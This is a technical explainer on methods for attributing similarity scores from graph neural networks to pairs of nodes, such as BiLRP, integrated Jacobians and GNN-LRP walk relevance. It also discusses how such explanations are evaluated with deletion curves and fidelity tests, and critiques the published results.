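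Applied literally, the rule needs a number for every pair of neurons in every layer. But in the top layer, a pair has relevance only if both neurons represent the same coordinate m, and its relevance is then the product of their activations. Eberle and colleagues prove that this product structure survives each step down to the input, so that

$$R_{pq} = \sum_{m=1}^{h} R_{pm}\,R'_{qm},$$

where h is the number of embedding dimensions and $R_{pm}$ is the relevance that ordinary LRP gives node p for coordinate m. The calculation therefore takes one backward pass per dimension on each side, or 128 passes for 64-dimensional embeddings. In the image network that Eberle and colleagues studied, a picture of 128 by 128 pixels has an embedding of 8,192 numbers, so they added a random projection down to 100.

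The passes on one side do not depend on the other side, so a search tool could store each indexed item's relevance values and then explain any pair with a single matrix multiplication.

The pair scores add up exactly to the dot product if the network has no biases. Otherwise, part of each coordinate comes from the biases rather than from any node, so the pair scores cannot include its contribution to the dot product.

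### A test against a hand-written function

For most networks, nobody knows the correct explanation. Eberle and colleagues therefore wrote a similarity function by hand and trained a network to copy it. The function takes two sequences of six digits and counts the matches between them, so the correct explanation is a six-by-six grid that marks which digits match. The network received each digit as a vector of ten numbers, and the vectors for different digits were correlated to make the task harder. After 10,000 training steps, the mean squared error was 0.001, which Eberle and colleagues regard as a perfect copy.

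They compared the grid with four kinds of explanation. Multiplying the two inputs and squaring the result did not distinguish matching digits from others, since this ignores the network. Squaring the second derivatives was no better. Hessian times product came much closer to the grid but added spurious negative contributions. BiLRP with γ = 0.09 removed most of these and matched the grid best.

This is good evidence that pairwise methods can recover real matches, but the test favours BiLRP in two ways. First, the correct grid has no negative entries, so a setting that suppresses negative contributions will tend to move the result towards it. The same setting could hide pairs that really do lower the score in other graphs. Second, the best γ was small but not zero, and there is no correct grid to help find it when explaining an ordinary model. The test also assumes that two functions with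 the same outputs have the same explanation, although a network could count matches by a different calculation. Beyond this test, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used BiLRP to look for spurious matches in image encoders.

### Integrated Jacobians

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, get to pairs by extending integrated gradients to two inputs. They choose reference inputs r and r′, which play the role of baselines, and start from

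$$s(x, x') - s(r, x') - s(x, r') + s(r, r').$$

This is what x and x′ contribute jointly, beyond what each contributes when paired with a reference. For a dot product of separately computed embeddings, the expression equals

$$\sum_{i,j}(x_i - r_i)\,\big(J^\top J'\big)_{ij}\,(x'_j - r'_j), \qquad J_{mi} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \phi_m\big(r + \alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The matrix J is an integrated Jacobian. Each entry is the average slope of one embedding coordinate with respect to one input feature, along the straight line from the reference to the input. J′ is the corresponding matrix for the other side.

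The pair scores add up to s(x, x′) only if the three terms with a reference are zero. Möller and colleagues worked with sentence encoders, where no obvious input has a zero embedding. They took a string of padding tokens as the reference and subtracted its embedding from all others. They also replaced the cosine, which is undefined for a zero vector, with a dot product. These changes alter the scores, so they had to fine-tune the models again. In their best model, the rank correlation between cosine scores and human similarity ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9 (out of 100), a drop they call modest. But the attributions add up to the dot product, and the dot product's correlation with the ratings was only 82.6.

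Graph encoders can often avoid this step. Without biases, setting all features to zero gives a zero embedding. In a ReLU network the slopes are then also constant along the line, so integrated Jacobians reduce to Hessian times product. With biases, one can keep the original model and report the extra terms separately. If c and c′ are the embeddings of the two references, then

$$z_i^\top z_j = (z_i - c)^\top(z_j - c') + (z_i - c)^\top c' + c^\top(z_j - c') + c^\top c'.$$

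The first term splits into pairs of nodes, the next two split into single nodes, and the last is a constant. For example, if a bias added 1 to the first coordinate of both embeddings in the small graph, each would become (2, 1) and their dot product would be 5. The pairs would contribute 2, the single nodes would contribute 1 on each side, and the bias alone would contribute 1.

As with integrated gradients, the total differs slightly from the score unless the calculation uses enough points, and the number needed varies a lot. For their best model, Möller and colleagues got an average error of 0.005 with 50 points when they attributed the score to the token vectors in layer 9. Layer 7 needed 1,000 points for an error of 0.002, and shallower layers had not started to converge at 2,500. Another model of the same depth reached an error of 0.01 at the input with 2,500 points. Attributing to a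 late layer takes less computation, but the vectors there already mix information from the whole sentence, as a node's vector in a GNN mixes in information from its neighbours. GNNs usually have only a few layers, so the sum should converge faster, although these experiments did not include any GNNs.

A short list of top pairs can also mislead, as the sentence experiments show. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the 5% of token pairs with the largest attributions added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Large positive and negative contributions often cancelled. Reducing the standard deviation to below 5 points required at least 78% of token pairs. Two 200-node receptive fields form 40,000 node pairs, so an explanation may have to group nodes, for instance by functional group in a molecule. Adding up the pair scores within groups leaves the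 total unchanged.

Möller and colleagues call the attributions provably correct because they add up to the score, but this property, completeness, is not enough to prove them correct. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, where they write that no current method is guaranteed to be faithful. They also mention an approximate version of integrated Jacobians that works on existing models without retraining and correlates sufficiently well with the exact one.

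### Pairs for a cosine

The simplest way to explain a cosine is to divide each pair score by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. In the example both lengths are √2, so every entry in the table halves and the total becomes 1, the cosine of a and b. This shows where the similarity comes from but treats the lengths as fixed.

If the lengths may vary, Hessian times product on the cosine gives +0.083 for x–b and y–w, −0.083 for x–w and y–b, and 0 for every pair that includes a or z. These scores add up to zero, as gradient times input scores do for a cosine, but they still show which nodes match. Node gradients would give every node a score of 0 here, because the cosine is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is therefore zero.

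This calculation needs the same backward passes as before, plus a small matrix of the cosine's mixed derivatives with respect to the two embeddings. The method works for any smooth score that a model computes from two separately encoded embeddings, but the pair attributions add up to the score only in special cases such as the dot product.

### Scoring walks through a graph

In a GNN, a node's features can reach an embedding by several routes. If the small model runs for two rounds instead of one, a's embedding becomes (2, 2), and a's own features supply (1, 1) of it. Half of that contribution stays at a in both rounds. The other half passes to x, y and z in the first round and returns in the second. A node score combines the two halves, although deleting a's neighbours would remove only the second.

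*Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores each route, or walk, separately. A walk lists one node for the input and one for each layer, and it can stay at the same node between layers. In the two-round model, ten walks end at a. Walks are a natural unit because the adjacency matrix is used once per layer. For a ReLU network without biases, the output is therefore locally a sum of products, each containing one edge or self-link per layer.

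To score a walk, GNN-LRP propagates relevance backwards and keeps only the part that passes through the walk's node at each layer. Schnake and colleagues tested the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order that should raise the output fastest. For one network trained on synthetic graphs, the average output as nodes were added was 3.92 with GNN-LRP, 3.81 with GNNExplainer, 3.60 with LRP scores for single nodes and 1.39 with a random order. GNNExplainer did slightly better than GNN-LRP on a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences, at 20.23 against 20.05. The tests did not include similarity models.

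Each walk needs its own backward pass, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. If every node has nine neighbours, 1,000 walks end at a given node after three layers and 100,000 after five. Explaining a similarity score requires repeating these passes for each embedding dimension.

Two later conference papers, which appeared on arXiv only in 2026, avoid most of the computation. In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) compute the total score of all walks that stay inside a chosen subgraph in one backward pass. Because ab + ac = a(b + c), the pass can add up relevance over the subgraph's nodes at each layer instead of following every walk to its end. The amount of computation then grows linearly with depth.

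In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) find the highest-scoring walks in polynomial time by taking a maximum at each layer instead of a sum. The search is exact for walks through individual neurons but approximate for walks through nodes, because a node-level walk's score is the sum of many neuron-level walks' scores, and the best neuron-level walk may not lie on the best node-level one.

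The subgraph method extends directly to similarity scores. To measure how much a ring in one molecule contributes by matching a ring in another, one multiplies the two rings' scores for each embedding coordinate and adds up the products. Finding the highest-scoring pair of walks is harder because each pair's score is a sum over coordinates, which causes the same problem as in the node-level search.

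### A node-pair matrix for a graph encoder

Schnake and colleagues point out that adding up all walks that start at the same node gives that node's ordinary LRP score. A node-pair matrix therefore does not require walks at all. For a GNN whose score is a dot product, the procedure is:

1. Compute the embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$.
2. For each coordinate of $z_i$, run one LRP pass back to the input features and add up the relevance within each node. Store the results in a matrix A with one row per node and one column per coordinate.
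3. Do the same for $z_j$ to get a matrix B.
4. Multiply the two to get the pair scores, $R = AB^\top$.
5. Compare the sum of R with the dot product. Any gap beyond rounding comes from biases.

For whole-graph embeddings, the readout is one more layer to propagate through. Step 2 also works with other methods, as long as the nodes' shares of each coordinate add up to that coordinate. Exact decompositions such as B-cos networks meet this condition, as do Shapley values computed for each coordinate from a baseline with a zero embedding. Eberle and colleagues note that other explanation methods could replace LRP, although the result would no longer follow from their Taylor expansion.

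The matrix also shows how a shared neighbour affects the score. In the earlier version of the graph, where b links to x and has no other neighbour, the dot product is 2 and x has both a row and a column. Their entries are 1/3 for x–b, 1/3 for x–x, 1/2 for a–x, 0 for y–x and 1/6 for z–x. These add up to 4/3, and setting x's features to zero lowers the dot product by the same amount. The x–x entry is the 1/3 that one-sided removal counted twice. In a nonlinear model, the sum and the drop may differ.

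Searches of arXiv found no published work that builds such a matrix for a graph encoder, though some may exist. Daza and colleagues, who score single edges, wrote in 2024 that they knew of no earlier work on explaining node similarity in GNNs. BiLRP and GNN-LRP, which could be combined to build the matrix, have been available since 2020, and Eberle, Müller and Montavon worked on both. Nobody appears to have tested the combination on graphs, so the case for it rests on the algebra and the digit test.

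### Models that compare the graphs during encoding

The factored form requires each embedding to depend only on its own input. *Graph Matching Networks for Learning the Similarity of Graph Structured Objects* (2019) presents a Siamese encoder, which meets this condition, and a graph matching network, which does not, because the nodes of each graph also collect information from the nodes of the other graph during encoding.

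Write $\phi_m(x, x')$ and $\psi_m(x, x')$ for coordinate m of the two embeddings, both of which now depend on both graphs. If the score is their dot product, its mixed derivative with respect to a feature $x_i$ in one graph and a feature $x'_j$ in the other is

$$\sum_m\left[\frac{\partial\phi_m}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial\psi_m}{\partial x'_j} + \frac{\partial\phi_m}{\partial x'_j}\frac{\partial\psi_m}{\partial x_i} + \psi_m\frac{\partial^2\phi_m}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_j} + \phi_m\frac{\partial^2\psi_m}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_j}\right].$$

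With a Siamese encoder, only the first product is non-zero. With other encoders, the last two terms can also be non-zero. They contain second derivatives of the encoder, which cannot be computed with separate backward passes for the two graphs. Stored relevance values also cannot be reused with these encoders, because they change with the other graph.

Pairwise attributions are still defined for models with cross-graph attention, because the starting formula of Möller and colleagues holds for any score with two inputs. Only the last step of their derivation assumes separate encoders. Without that step, the formula requires mixed derivatives at every combination of points on the two lines. With 50 points on each line, that is 2,500 combinations for every pair of graphs. Treating the cross-graph attention weights as constants would take less computation, but the attributions would leave out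 how the model computes its matches. They would also include pairs of nodes from the same graph, since each embedding contains features from both graphs.

Whether a model's encoder can be handled like a Siamese encoder depends on how the model computes the score after training. Tüzen and colleagues describe two models, EGSC and ERIC, that use cross-graph information during training but then encode each graph separately. The encoders of both models can therefore be handled this way, even though the final score is not a plain dot product.

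*SimGNN* (2018) encodes the nodes of the two graphs separately, then computes the dot product of every node in one graph with every node in the other. *Graph Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2020) explains that the model summarises these values in a histogram, which a final network combines with a comparison of the two graph embeddings. The matrix of dot products does not by itself explain the similarity score, because the histogram keeps only the number of pairs in each range of values. Reassigning the high values to different nodes would leave the histogram unchanged. The histogram's counts also have zero gradient with respect to the dot products almost everywhere, so gradients miss any influence that passes through the histogram.

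### Alignments as explanations

Some models output an alignment, which matches nodes in one graph to nodes in the other. *xNeuSM* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Quan, 2023) predicts whether a small query graph occurs inside a larger target graph, and where. It adds virtual edges between query nodes and target nodes with the same label, then runs message passing with attention, which assigns a learned weight to each edge. The last layer's attention weights on the virtual edges serve as the alignment. The training objective rewards both correct yes-or-no answers and high weights for true matches.

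The highest-ranked match was correct for 99.8% of query nodes on KKI, a data set of brain networks, but for only 25% on COX2, a set of molecules with few distinct node labels. These figures compare the alignment with the true mapping, and only for queries that occur in the target. They do not measure whether the model's yes-or-no answer depends on the alignment.

The COX2 results suggest that the model's answer may not depend very closely on the node matching in its attention weights. On that dataset, the model still separated queries that occur in the target from those that don't almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 out of 1. Part of the discrepancy between detection and matching could come from symmetric molecules, which have several valid mappings. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the virtual edges on KKI, accuracy fell from 0.98 to at most 0.67, so the answer does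 depend on information that crosses between the graphs. But the model spreads that information over several steps, subtracts the vectors it gets without virtual edges, averages over the query nodes and applies further layers. An attention weight from the last layer therefore does not measure how much a match affects the final score.

Optimal-transport methods tie the alignment more closely to the score. They give each node a certain mass and look for the cheapest way to move the mass of one graph onto the other. If $T_{pq}$ is the mass that moves from p to q and $C_{pq}$ is the cost per unit, the basic form of the distance is

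$$\sum_{p,q} T_{pq}\,C_{pq},$$

so each pair's contribution can be read off directly. Tüzen and colleagues describe two methods of this kind for graph edit distance: GEDIOT, which learns from labelled pairs, and GEDGW, which needs no labels. GEDGW also uses the Gromov–Wasserstein discrepancy, which compares the relation between two nodes in one graph with the relation between their matches in the other. That part of the distance belongs to pairs of matches and has no unique division among single ones.

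Both methods can also turn their matching into an edit path, a list of changes that transforms one graph into the other. The path's length is an upper bound on the true edit distance. Anyone can check the path against the graphs, so it is a valid explanation of how they differ, whether or not it reflects how a model made its prediction.

An alignment may fully determine the score without explaining it in terms of the input nodes. If the costs come from final-layer embeddings, each node's vector already contains information from its neighbours. Opitz and colleagues give the same warning about text models that align final-layer word vectors. In the small graph, one round of message passing gives both b and w the embedding (1, 1). An alignment based on these embeddings cannot distinguish x–b from x–w, although their pair scores computed from the input features are 0.333 and 0.

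## Testing an explanation by changing the graph

Gradients, Shapley values and learned masks can give different explanations of the same similarity score. One way to choose between them is to change the graph according to each explanation and see whether the score changes as predicted. If an explanation identifies the edges that make two papers similar, removing those edges should lower the score more than removing the same number of random edges would.

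Borile and colleagues ran tests of this kind for link prediction, and Daza and colleagues ran them for node similarity. Integrated gradients outperformed GNNExplainer in both studies. But the node similarity result has more exceptions than the paper's summary suggests, and GNNExplainer did poorly partly because of the test's design.

### Changing many parts at once

Testing one explanation takes five steps:

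1. Run the model on the intact graph and record the similarity score.
2. Rank the edges, nodes or features by attribution, from the most positive to the most negative.
3. Keep only the top-ranked parts, or remove them and keep the rest.
4. Run the trained model on the changed graph, without retraining it, and recompute both embeddings.
5. Compare the new score with the original one, and with the score after the same change to randomly chosen parts.

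Leave-one-out removal also recomputes the score, but it removes only one part at a time. Step 3 changes many parts at once, so it can expose errors that leave-one-out misses, such as attributions of zero for two duplicate neighbours.

Edges are the easiest to test because changing them leaves all the nodes in place. To test a node, one must again choose between deleting it and setting its features to zero.

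### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion curves test the whole ranking, whereas a single cutoff between important and unimportant parts tests only one point in it. An insertion curve plots the output as edges (or features) are added in ranked order, starting from none. A deletion curve plots the output as they are removed in the same order, starting from the intact graph. With a good ranking, the insertion curve rises early and the deletion curve falls early. Borile and colleagues adapted both curves from a test that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed for image models in 2018.

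To reduce a curve to one number, they compare it with the average curve for many random orders. Let $A_+$ be the area between the two curves where the explanation's curve is higher, and $A_-$ the area where it is lower. Let U be the whole area above the random curve and L the whole area below it. The area scores are

$$s_{\text{ins}} = \frac{A_+}{U} - \frac{A_-}{L}, \qquad s_{\text{del}} = \frac{A_-}{L} - \frac{A_+}{U}.$$

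Both scores lie between −1 and 1, and a ranking no better than random gets about 0.

With the divisor fixed at 3, the edges to x, z and y in the five-node graph contribute 1/3, 1/6 and 0 to the dot product of a and b, so the correct order is x, z, y.

| Edges added or removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding in ranked order | 0.5 | 0.833 | 1 | 1 |
| Adding in random order (average) | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
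| Removing in ranked order | 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing in random order (average) | 1 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

The area between the ranked and random curves is 0.111 in both directions. For insertion, the area above the random curve is 0.25, so the score is 0.44. For deletion, the area below the random curve is 0.75, so the score is 0.15. The ranking is perfect, but neither score is close to 1, because that would require a few edges to account for almost all of the output, and here a's own features account for half. The example also shows why Borile and colleagues warn against comparing insertion scores with deletion scores.

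The sigmoid in a link predictor can lower deletion scores further. If removing everything reduces the dot product to 0, the probability falls only to 0.5. When the area under the random curve is 0.75 and the probability never drops below 0.5, even an ideal explanation has a deletion score of at most 1/3.

Area scores for a cosine also require choosing a lower limit for the area L, because a cosine can be negative. Removing the edges to x, z and y in that order changes the cosine of a and b from 0.707 to 0.555, then to 0.514, and then back to 0.707. The deletion score is 0.15 if the area stops at 0 and 0.06 if it extends down to −1. The cosine returns to 0.707 because the rankings are signed. The edge to y lowers the cosine, so it is ranked last, and removing it raises the cosine again.

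### Graphs with known answers

Borile and colleagues first tested explanations on the two types of synthetic graph described earlier. In the stochastic block model, whose nodes link mainly within their own group, the correct explanation of a link consists of the edges inside the group. In the Watts–Strogatz graph, it consists of the edges that complete a triangle with the predicted link. Each node's only feature was its identity. The researchers excluded from the evaluation the few links that the generators placed at random.

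They used a variational graph autoencoder and a graph isomorphism network (GIN) as encoders. A GIN sums neighbours' vectors and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. They generated explanations with GNNExplainer, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Deconvolution, a backpropagation method developed for image models that gives signed scores.

GNNExplainer left out unimportant edges better than the other methods on the block model with a GIN, but it missed many important ones. Its masks were sparse, while the correct explanation included many edges. It did about as well as the others on the Watts–Strogatz graph, where the correct explanation is sparse. GNNExplainer's tendency to select small subgraphs therefore helps or hurts depending on how many edges the model uses. If a similarity score depends on dozens of shared citations, a short list of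 edges could be accurate and still leave out most of the reason for the score.

This test also assumes that a well-trained model follows the rule that generated the graph. If the model learned a different rule that gives the same predictions, a faithful explanation would get a lower score.

### Area scores on real graphs

On real graphs nobody knows the correct explanation, so Borile and colleagues used area scores. They tested on two citation networks, Cora and PubMed, and a network of 1,514 approved drugs with 48,514 known interactions. The table gives the median area scores for edges, using a model with a GIN encoder and a dot product followed by a sigmoid.

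| Method | Cora, insertion | PubMed, insertion | Drugs, insertion | Cora, deletion | PubMed, deletion | Drugs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Deconvolution | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| LRP | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.23 |

Integrated gradients has the highest median in every column, though it ties with Deconvolution for deletion on Cora. The scores vary a lot from link to link, with standard deviations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for insertion. The gap between integrated gradients and GNNExplainer on Cora is still large, but the top three methods are too close to separate for insertion on the drug network.

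A high score is also most useful for the drug network. A drug there has 64 known interactions on average, so even a shallow GNN uses far more edges than a pharmacologist could read through. An insertion score of 0.96 means a small share of these edges brings the predicted probability close to its final value.

When the test used features instead of edges, integrated gradients again came first on all three data sets, with insertion scores of 0.88 to 0.96. GNNExplainer scored 0.86 on Cora with features, compared with 0.13 with edges. But Borile and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's output depends strongly on its settings, which makes it hard to use without tuning.

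LRP's failure is surprising because, in a ReLU network without biases, its basic form ranks features in the same order as integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. On Cora, however, the feature insertion scores were 0.01 for LRP and 0.96 for integrated gradients. The paper does not identify the cause, which could be biases, the small stabilising term in the LRP rule, the treatment of the decoder or the software. Anyone who builds a node-pair matrix from LRP passes should therefore first run a deletion test on it or compare it with the same matrix built from gradient times input.

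None of these area scores involves a cosine, which Borile and colleagues used only on the synthetic graphs.

### Three criteria for explanations of similarity

Daza and colleagues tested explanations of the cosine similarity between two nodes directly. They proposed that a good explanation should meet three criteria:

- **Actionable:** keeping the edges on one side of a threshold changes the score in a predictable direction.
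- **Consistent:** keeping the edges above the threshold has a different effect from keeping those below it.
- **Sparse:** a small share of the edges is enough to produce these effects.

The threshold is 0 for gradients and integrated gradients, which give signed values, and 0.5 for GNNExplainer, whose weights run from 0 to 1. Let $M_a$ contain the attributions at or above the threshold, with zeros elsewhere, and let $M_b$ contain those below it. The two fidelity values are the changes in the score s when the model runs with only one of these sets of edges:

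$$\mathrm{Fid}_a = s(A \odot M_a) - s(A), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_b = s(A \odot M_b) - s(A).$$

A positive value means the score went up, the opposite of the convention for leave-one-out removal. In the small graph, the gradient of the cosine is positive for the edge to x, zero for the edge to z and negative for the edge to y. Keeping the edges to x and z at full strength raises the cosine from 0.707 to 0.832, so $\mathrm{Fid}_a$ is 0.125. Keeping only the edge to y lowers the cosine to 0.514, so $\mathrm{Fid}_b$ is −0.193.

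To measure consistency, Daza and colleagues count how often the score rises and falls over many pairs of nodes. If it rises $a_1$ times and falls $a_2$ times with the edges above the threshold, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ times with those below, the effect overlap is

$$EO = \frac{\min(a_1, b_1) + \min(a_2, b_2)}{\max(a_1, b_1) + \max(a_2, b_2)}.$$

Suppose we test 100 pairs. With the edges above the threshold, the score rises for 95 pairs and falls for 5. With the edges below it, the score rises for 3 and falls for 97. The overlap is (3 + 5)/(95 + 97) = 8/192, or about 0.04. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of edges always change the score in opposite directions.

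The formula has a simpler form if every intervention changes the score. Let d be the difference between the two shares of pairs whose score rises, here 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. Then

$$EO = \frac{1-d}{1+d}.$$

So the overlap depends only on how far apart the two shares are, not on the sizes of the changes or on which set raises the score. Reversing all the signs in an explanation would leave the overlap unchanged, so the overlap has to be reported with the fidelity values.

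The simpler form also changes how to read an overlap of 0.5. It means that the share of pairs whose score rises differs by 33 percentage points between the two sets of edges, for instance 67% against 34%, which is a weak signal but better than chance. Daza and colleagues take values around 0.4 to 0.5 to mean that the score rises in almost half the cases and falls in the rest, but if both sets of edges raised the score for exactly half the pairs, the overlap would be 1.

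### Results on seven graphs

The main experiments trained a two-layer GCN without labels in four ways: graph autoencoders, variational graph autoencoders, Deep Graph Infomax and GRACE. Of the seven graphs, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, in which linked papers tend to be similar. In Chameleon, Squirrel and Actor, linked nodes are often dissimilar. Chameleon and Squirrel consist of Wikipedia pages and the hyperlinks between them, and Actor links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page. The last graph, DBpedia50k, is a knowledge graph of about 30,000 entities. It has no node features, so Daza and colleagues also trained an input vector for each entity.

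The table shows the results for graph autoencoders. "Above" and "below" are the average fidelity values for the two sets of edges.

| Graph | GNNExplainer: above / below | GNNExplainer: overlap | Gradients: overlap | Integrated gradients: above / below | Integrated gradients: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.133 / 0.019 | 0.451 | 0.033 | 0.279 / −0.067 | 0.013 |
| Citeseer | 0.130 / 0.029 | 0.406 | 0.129 | 0.366 / −0.025 | 0.098 |
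| Pubmed | 0.136 / 0.202 | 0.532 | 0.141 | 0.443 / −0.144 | 0.011 |
| Chameleon | 0.292 / 0.353 | 0.531 | 0.125 | 0.718 / −0.180 | 0.030 |
| Actor | 0.134 / 0.209 | 0.521 | 0.120 | 0.555 / −0.392 | 0.008 |
| Squirrel | 0.386 / 0.357 | 0.411 | 0.160 | 0.755 / −0.317 | 0.038 |
| DBpedia50k | 0.057 / −0.073 | 0.564 | 0.050 | 0.149 / −0.213 | 0.028 |

On Cora, the overlaps correspond to a difference of 38 percentage points for GNNExplainer, 94 for gradients and 97 for integrated gradients. For every graph in the table, keeping the edges with positive integrated gradients raised the average similarity, and keeping those with negative ones lowered it. With GNNExplainer, the average similarity usually rose whether the edges kept were those the mask rated important or those it rated unimportant, and on three graphs it rose more with the unimportant edges.

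Daza and colleagues then tested how sparse integrated-gradients explanations could be for graph-autoencoder embeddings. They dropped the edges with values closest to zero, in steps of 10%, until only a tenth of each set remained. The fidelity values and the overlap stayed almost constant. However, a tenth can still be a lot of edges. A page in Squirrel has about 83 links on average, so there can be thousands of edges within two steps of a page, and the reduced explanation may contain hundreds. On Cora, where the average is four, it would often contain only a few.

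An appendix repeats the experiments with other architectures. SGC is a GCN without the nonlinearities between layers. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors when combining them, and MixHop collects information from several distances within one layer. The DBpedia50k experiments also use R-GCN, which learns different weights for different types of relation. With autoencoders of either kind, the edges with positive integrated gradients raised the average score in every combination. GNNExplainer often did worse with these architectures than with a GCN. Many of its overlaps were above 0.8, which means the two shares differed by less than 12 percentage points.

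### Where the pattern breaks

Daza and colleagues write that keeping edges above the gradient threshold always raises the similarity score in the main experiments, but their results for Deep Graph Infomax on Actor are an exception. With integrated gradients, keeping the edges with positive values lowered the average score by 0.087, keeping those with negative values lowered it by 0.373, and the overlap was 0.491. With plain gradients, the overlap was 0.511. Even where the averages match the claim, an overlap above 0 means that the scores of some individual pairs changed in the wrong direction.

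The appendix contains many more exceptions, nearly all of them for Deep Graph Infomax. The table counts the graphs, out of the first six, where keeping the edges with positive values lowered the average similarity. The counts are the same for plain and integrated gradients.

| Architecture, trained with Deep Graph Infomax | Graphs where "positive" edges lowered the score |
|---|---|
| GCN | 1 of 6 |
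| SGC | 3 of 6 |
| GraphSAGE | 6 of 6 |
| MixHop | 6 of 6 |

On Cora with GraphSAGE, integrated gradients had an overlap of 0.959, which means the two shares of rising scores differed by only 2 percentage points. For the other three training methods, integrated gradients had one such exception in 87 combinations of method, architecture and graph, which was GRACE with MixHop on Actor.

For the GCN, Daza and colleagues suggest that Deep Graph Infomax produces poorer embeddings on graphs where linked nodes are dissimilar, and that these embeddings react badly to changes in the graph. This fits the results for Actor but can't explain why GraphSAGE and MixHop also failed on Cora and Citeseer, where linked papers tend to be similar.

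The appendix discusses GraphSAGE as a special case and doesn't mention that MixHop shows the same pattern. It plausibly describes GraphSAGE's similarity function as fragile, since almost any intervention lowers the score. Its other two arguments are weaker. It argues that gradients remain preferable because they cause larger changes, but a large fall after keeping the edges that supposedly raise the score shows that the sign was wrong, and a user who acted on it would be misled. It also attributes GNNExplainer's lower overlap to effects close to zero, but the overlap counts only signs, so small effects do not lower it by themselves. If they were small enough for the signs to be random, the overlap would approach 1. GNNExplainer's effects also weren't always small. On Citeseer with GraphSAGE, keeping the low-weight edges lowered the average score by 0.365.

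In practice, the training method therefore matters at least as much as the choice between plain and integrated gradients. Users can expect the signs to be right for most pairs if they have an autoencoder, but should check them on their own model first if it was trained with Deep Graph Infomax.

### Which pairs the averages describe

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so scores can rise a lot on average only if they started low. On Squirrel, keeping the edges with positive integrated gradients raised the autoencoder's scores by 0.755 on average, so the original scores of the tested pairs averaged at most 0.245. On Chameleon, they averaged at most 0.282.

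The pairs at the top of search results have scores near 1, which can hardly rise, so we can learn little about them from the averages for Squirrel and Chameleon. A test for search results should draw its pairs from the top of real rankings and report their results separately.

### A sign test for masks without signs

The overlap test suits gradients because the threshold of 0 separates edges that should raise the score from edges that should lower it. GNNExplainer's threshold of 0.5 instead separates edges by whether they matter to its objective. If that objective is to preserve the score, a perfect mask would leave the score almost unchanged, and tiny errors would determine whether it counted as a rise or a fall. Suppose a mask meets this objective, and the score rises for 50 of 100 pairs with the edges above the threshold but falls for all 100 with those below. The overlap is then 50/150,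 or 0.33, about ten times the value for gradients on Cora.

Daza and colleagues give GNNExplainer's usual cross-entropy objective, which needs a label, but a cosine has none. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether they optimised the masks to preserve the score or to maximise it. The results fit preservation better. He and colleagues showed for classifiers that a mask that maximises an output mostly keeps the edges with positive gradients. A mask that maximises the cosine should therefore have come close to passing the sign test, unless it shrank towards the empty graph. In several combinations, however, keeping the high-weight edges lowered the average similarity, by 0.120 for GRACE on DBpedia50k.

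A fairer test for a preserving mask would keep a fixed number of edges and measure how far the score moves in either direction. The published averages don't show this, because large rises and large falls could cancel out. For Deep Graph Infomax on Cora, GNNExplainer's high-weight edges changed the score by only 0.015 on average, compared with 0.283 for integrated gradients, but GNNExplainer's low-weight edges also changed it by only 0.032.

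Despite this objection, GNNExplainer is still unsuitable for someone who wants to know what raises a similarity score and what lowers it. A preserving mask can't distinguish the two, as the overlap test correctly shows. But the objection does mean that the test can't show that the masks were bad at finding a subgraph that reproduces the score.

### The missing random baseline

Daza and colleagues' tables have no row for randomly chosen edges, so it is hard to tell how much of a change comes from which edges were chosen and how much comes from running the model on a graph with fewer edges.

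The GNNExplainer results suggest that removing edges can itself change the similarity scores. With a GCN autoencoder, keeping either of GNNExplainer's two edge sets raised the average similarity on all six of the first graphs, even though the sets are complementary. If removing edges tends to raise the cosine in these models, removing random edges would also produce part of the 0.279 rise for integrated gradients on Cora. The fall of 0.067 from keeping the negative edges is smaller but more convincing, because it is in the opposite direction. The sparsity test also helps, because dropping 90% of the edges from each set left both graphs sparse, yet the scores still moved in opposite directions.

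Adding the baseline would take little compute. For each pair, one would draw as many random edges from the receptive fields as the explanation keeps, recompute the cosine, and repeat this perhaps 20 times. The baseline could change the conclusions considerably, because Borile and colleagues found that edge rankings for a variational graph autoencoder on Cora hardly beat random order.

### Negative edge weights

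It is also unclear what the experiments did to the edges. The formulas for $M_a$ and $M_b$ keep the attribution values themselves and multiply the adjacency matrix by them. For gradients, every value below the threshold is negative. If the experiments followed these formulas literally, a citation of strength 1 could become one of strength −0.1, and the model would subtract the neighbour's features instead of adding them. In a GCN that recomputes its link counts from these weights, a count could fall below zero, which would leave its square root undefined.

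In the small graph, this reverses the result. The gradient of the cosine with respect to the edge to y is −0.118. Keeping this edge at full strength lowers the cosine from 0.707 to 0.514. Keeping it with a weight of −0.118 moves a's embedding from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.461), slightly away from y, and raises the cosine to 0.735, so an edge that lowers the similarity would appear to raise it.

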